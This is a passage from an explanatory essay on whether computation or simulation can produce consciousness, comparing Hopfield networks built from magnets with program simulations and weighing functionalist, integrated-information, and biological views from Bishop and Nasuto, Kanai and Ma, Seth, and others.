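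Bishop and Nasuto find some experimental support for their view in a small robot steered by rat neurons, which Nasuto and his colleagues grew on an array of electrodes. The neurons were alive and received signals from the robot's surroundings, but the system gave no sign of understanding or of acting for itself. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue is not enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. A functionalist would have predicted the same result, because the small culture also lacks the organisation of a rat's brain.

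Ron Chrisley makes a different objection, which Bishop and Nasuto discuss. Even if computation alone cannot produce consciousness, it might be an essential part of something that can, just as a McLaren can contribute to a Grand Prix win even though driving one is not enough to win. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes alone would produce consciousness, and that "computation" would only be a name for some of them. This reply is convincing only if computation is nothing more than a description, so the argument again depends on the premises about the mapmaker.

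### Would a simulated network have the same mind?

Suppose part of a brain settles, as the fly's compass seems to, and the settling contributes to a mind. A programmer could simulate it by calculating the next state of each unit in turn. It is not obvious whether the simulation would have whatever mental properties the original has.

An engineer could build the three-unit Hopfield network from magnets, which would lose energy as heat while they settled. A program could do the same job by storing three numbers and updating them in turn. A table could also give the right answers with eight rows, one for each starting state. Four of these states lead to the stored pattern and four to its mirror image. A table for 100 units would need about 10³⁰ rows.

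The program resembles the magnets more closely than the table does. If someone flips a unit after the network has settled, the magnets flip it back, and so does the program at its next update, but the table has no units to flip. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* uses this kind of contrast to show that two systems can give the same answers without being organised the same way. It does not suggest that a Hopfield network is conscious, since the network has no model of itself and meets few of the other conditions that theories of consciousness propose.

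Kanai and Ma show that two programs can also differ, less obviously, in how they store their variables. Their example has two binary variables, x and y. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the current input is 1. One machine stores x and y in two memory cells and overwrites them at every step. Another uses a fresh pair of cells for each step and writes to each cell only once. For a run of any fixed length, the two machines give the same outputs. But to hold y at 0, an experimenter has to clamp one cell in the first machine and a different cell for every step in the second. Kanai and Ma conclude that the machines have different internal organisation, and leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness.

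On a strict reading, a program that simulates the Hopfield network by overwriting its three numbers would share the magnets' organisation, but one that saved each round in a new part of memory might not. This is odd, because few programmers would expect their way of storing data to decide whether a simulation had experiences.

Kanai and Ma prove that if experience depends only on internal organisation of this kind, any system with the same organisation has the same experience, even if people call it a simulation. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions, but it shows that a critic has to name something that consciousness needs and the simulation lacks. Pointing out that simulated water doesn't make the computer wet is not enough, because some things, such as addition, are still real when simulated.

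One candidate is continuous change, since real units pass through every value in between, while a program moves in steps and rounds its numbers. Kanai and Ma suggest that a good approximation is enough if small differences in organisation make only small differences to experience. That may fail near a ridge between two valleys. For the soap film on a square, slightly different rounding could make a simulation settle into the other network. The simulated film would still have the same two valleys as the real film, but it would not have followed the real film's path.

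### Why the physical process might matter

Under integrated information theory, the physical machine is clearly a stronger candidate for consciousness than a laptop simulating it. According to the theory, consciousness is a system's power to affect itself, measured over its physical parts. Magnets in a network pull directly on one another, whereas numbers in a laptop's memory interact only when the processor fetches them, combines them and writes back the result. In 2024 Graham Findlay and colleagues used the theory to argue that a computer could reproduce everything another system does without having its experience.

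Kanai and Ma object that the theory starts from the wrong parts. They argue that taking the hardware elements as the units is itself a choice made from outside, and that combinations of those elements may capture the computer's own organisation better. They also question the theory's rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. If that rule is false, the simulated network might have experiences at its own level, whatever happens in the transistors. But if any combination of hardware variables can count as a unit, someone might choose the combinations to get the desired answer, as Putnam did with his labels. To prevent this, their reply depends on the requirement that the units respond to disturbances in the right way.

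On Seth's view, settling into a lowest-energy state makes no difference by itself to whether a system is conscious. He connects consciousness with the processes that keep organisms alive, and Gardels (2026) reports in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* that Seth won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize for challenging the idea that complex computation can give rise to consciousness. On this view, a network of magnets is no more likely to be conscious than a laptop, because nothing in it works to keep it going. Bishop and Nasuto add that a living cell continually makes and repairs its own parts, which neither a magnet nor a laptop does. They cite a proof by the mathematical biologist Aloisius Louie that a system either has this kind of closed organisation or lacks it, with nothing in between. But the proof concerns which systems maintain themselves, so it cannot show that only those systems have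 experiences.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru propose biological computationalism, a position between Seth's and the functionalists'. They accept that brains compute, but say the computation can't be separated from the material that does it. Neurons fire in separate spikes, but the spikes occur within continuous chemical and electrical changes. Small and large processes shape one another, and a limited supply of energy constrains them all. On this view, a chip whose voltages settle has something that a digital simulation of it lacks, because the chip works with continuous quantities and its physics does the calculating. But the chip has no metabolism and lacks the interaction between small and large processes, so Milinkovic and Aru would have little reason to think it conscious.

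The magnets and the program both recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy, so anyone who explains memory by computation can say that both remember. Only the magnets give off heat because their Ising energy is falling. The dispute is about whether experience is more like the remembering or the heat. Natesh Ganesh, whom Bishop and Nasuto cite, points out that existing observations cannot settle this, because every being we are confident is conscious is alive and also has the kind of organisation that functionalists care about. Bishop and Nasuto use this point against functionalism, but it counts equally against their own claim that metabolism is what matters.
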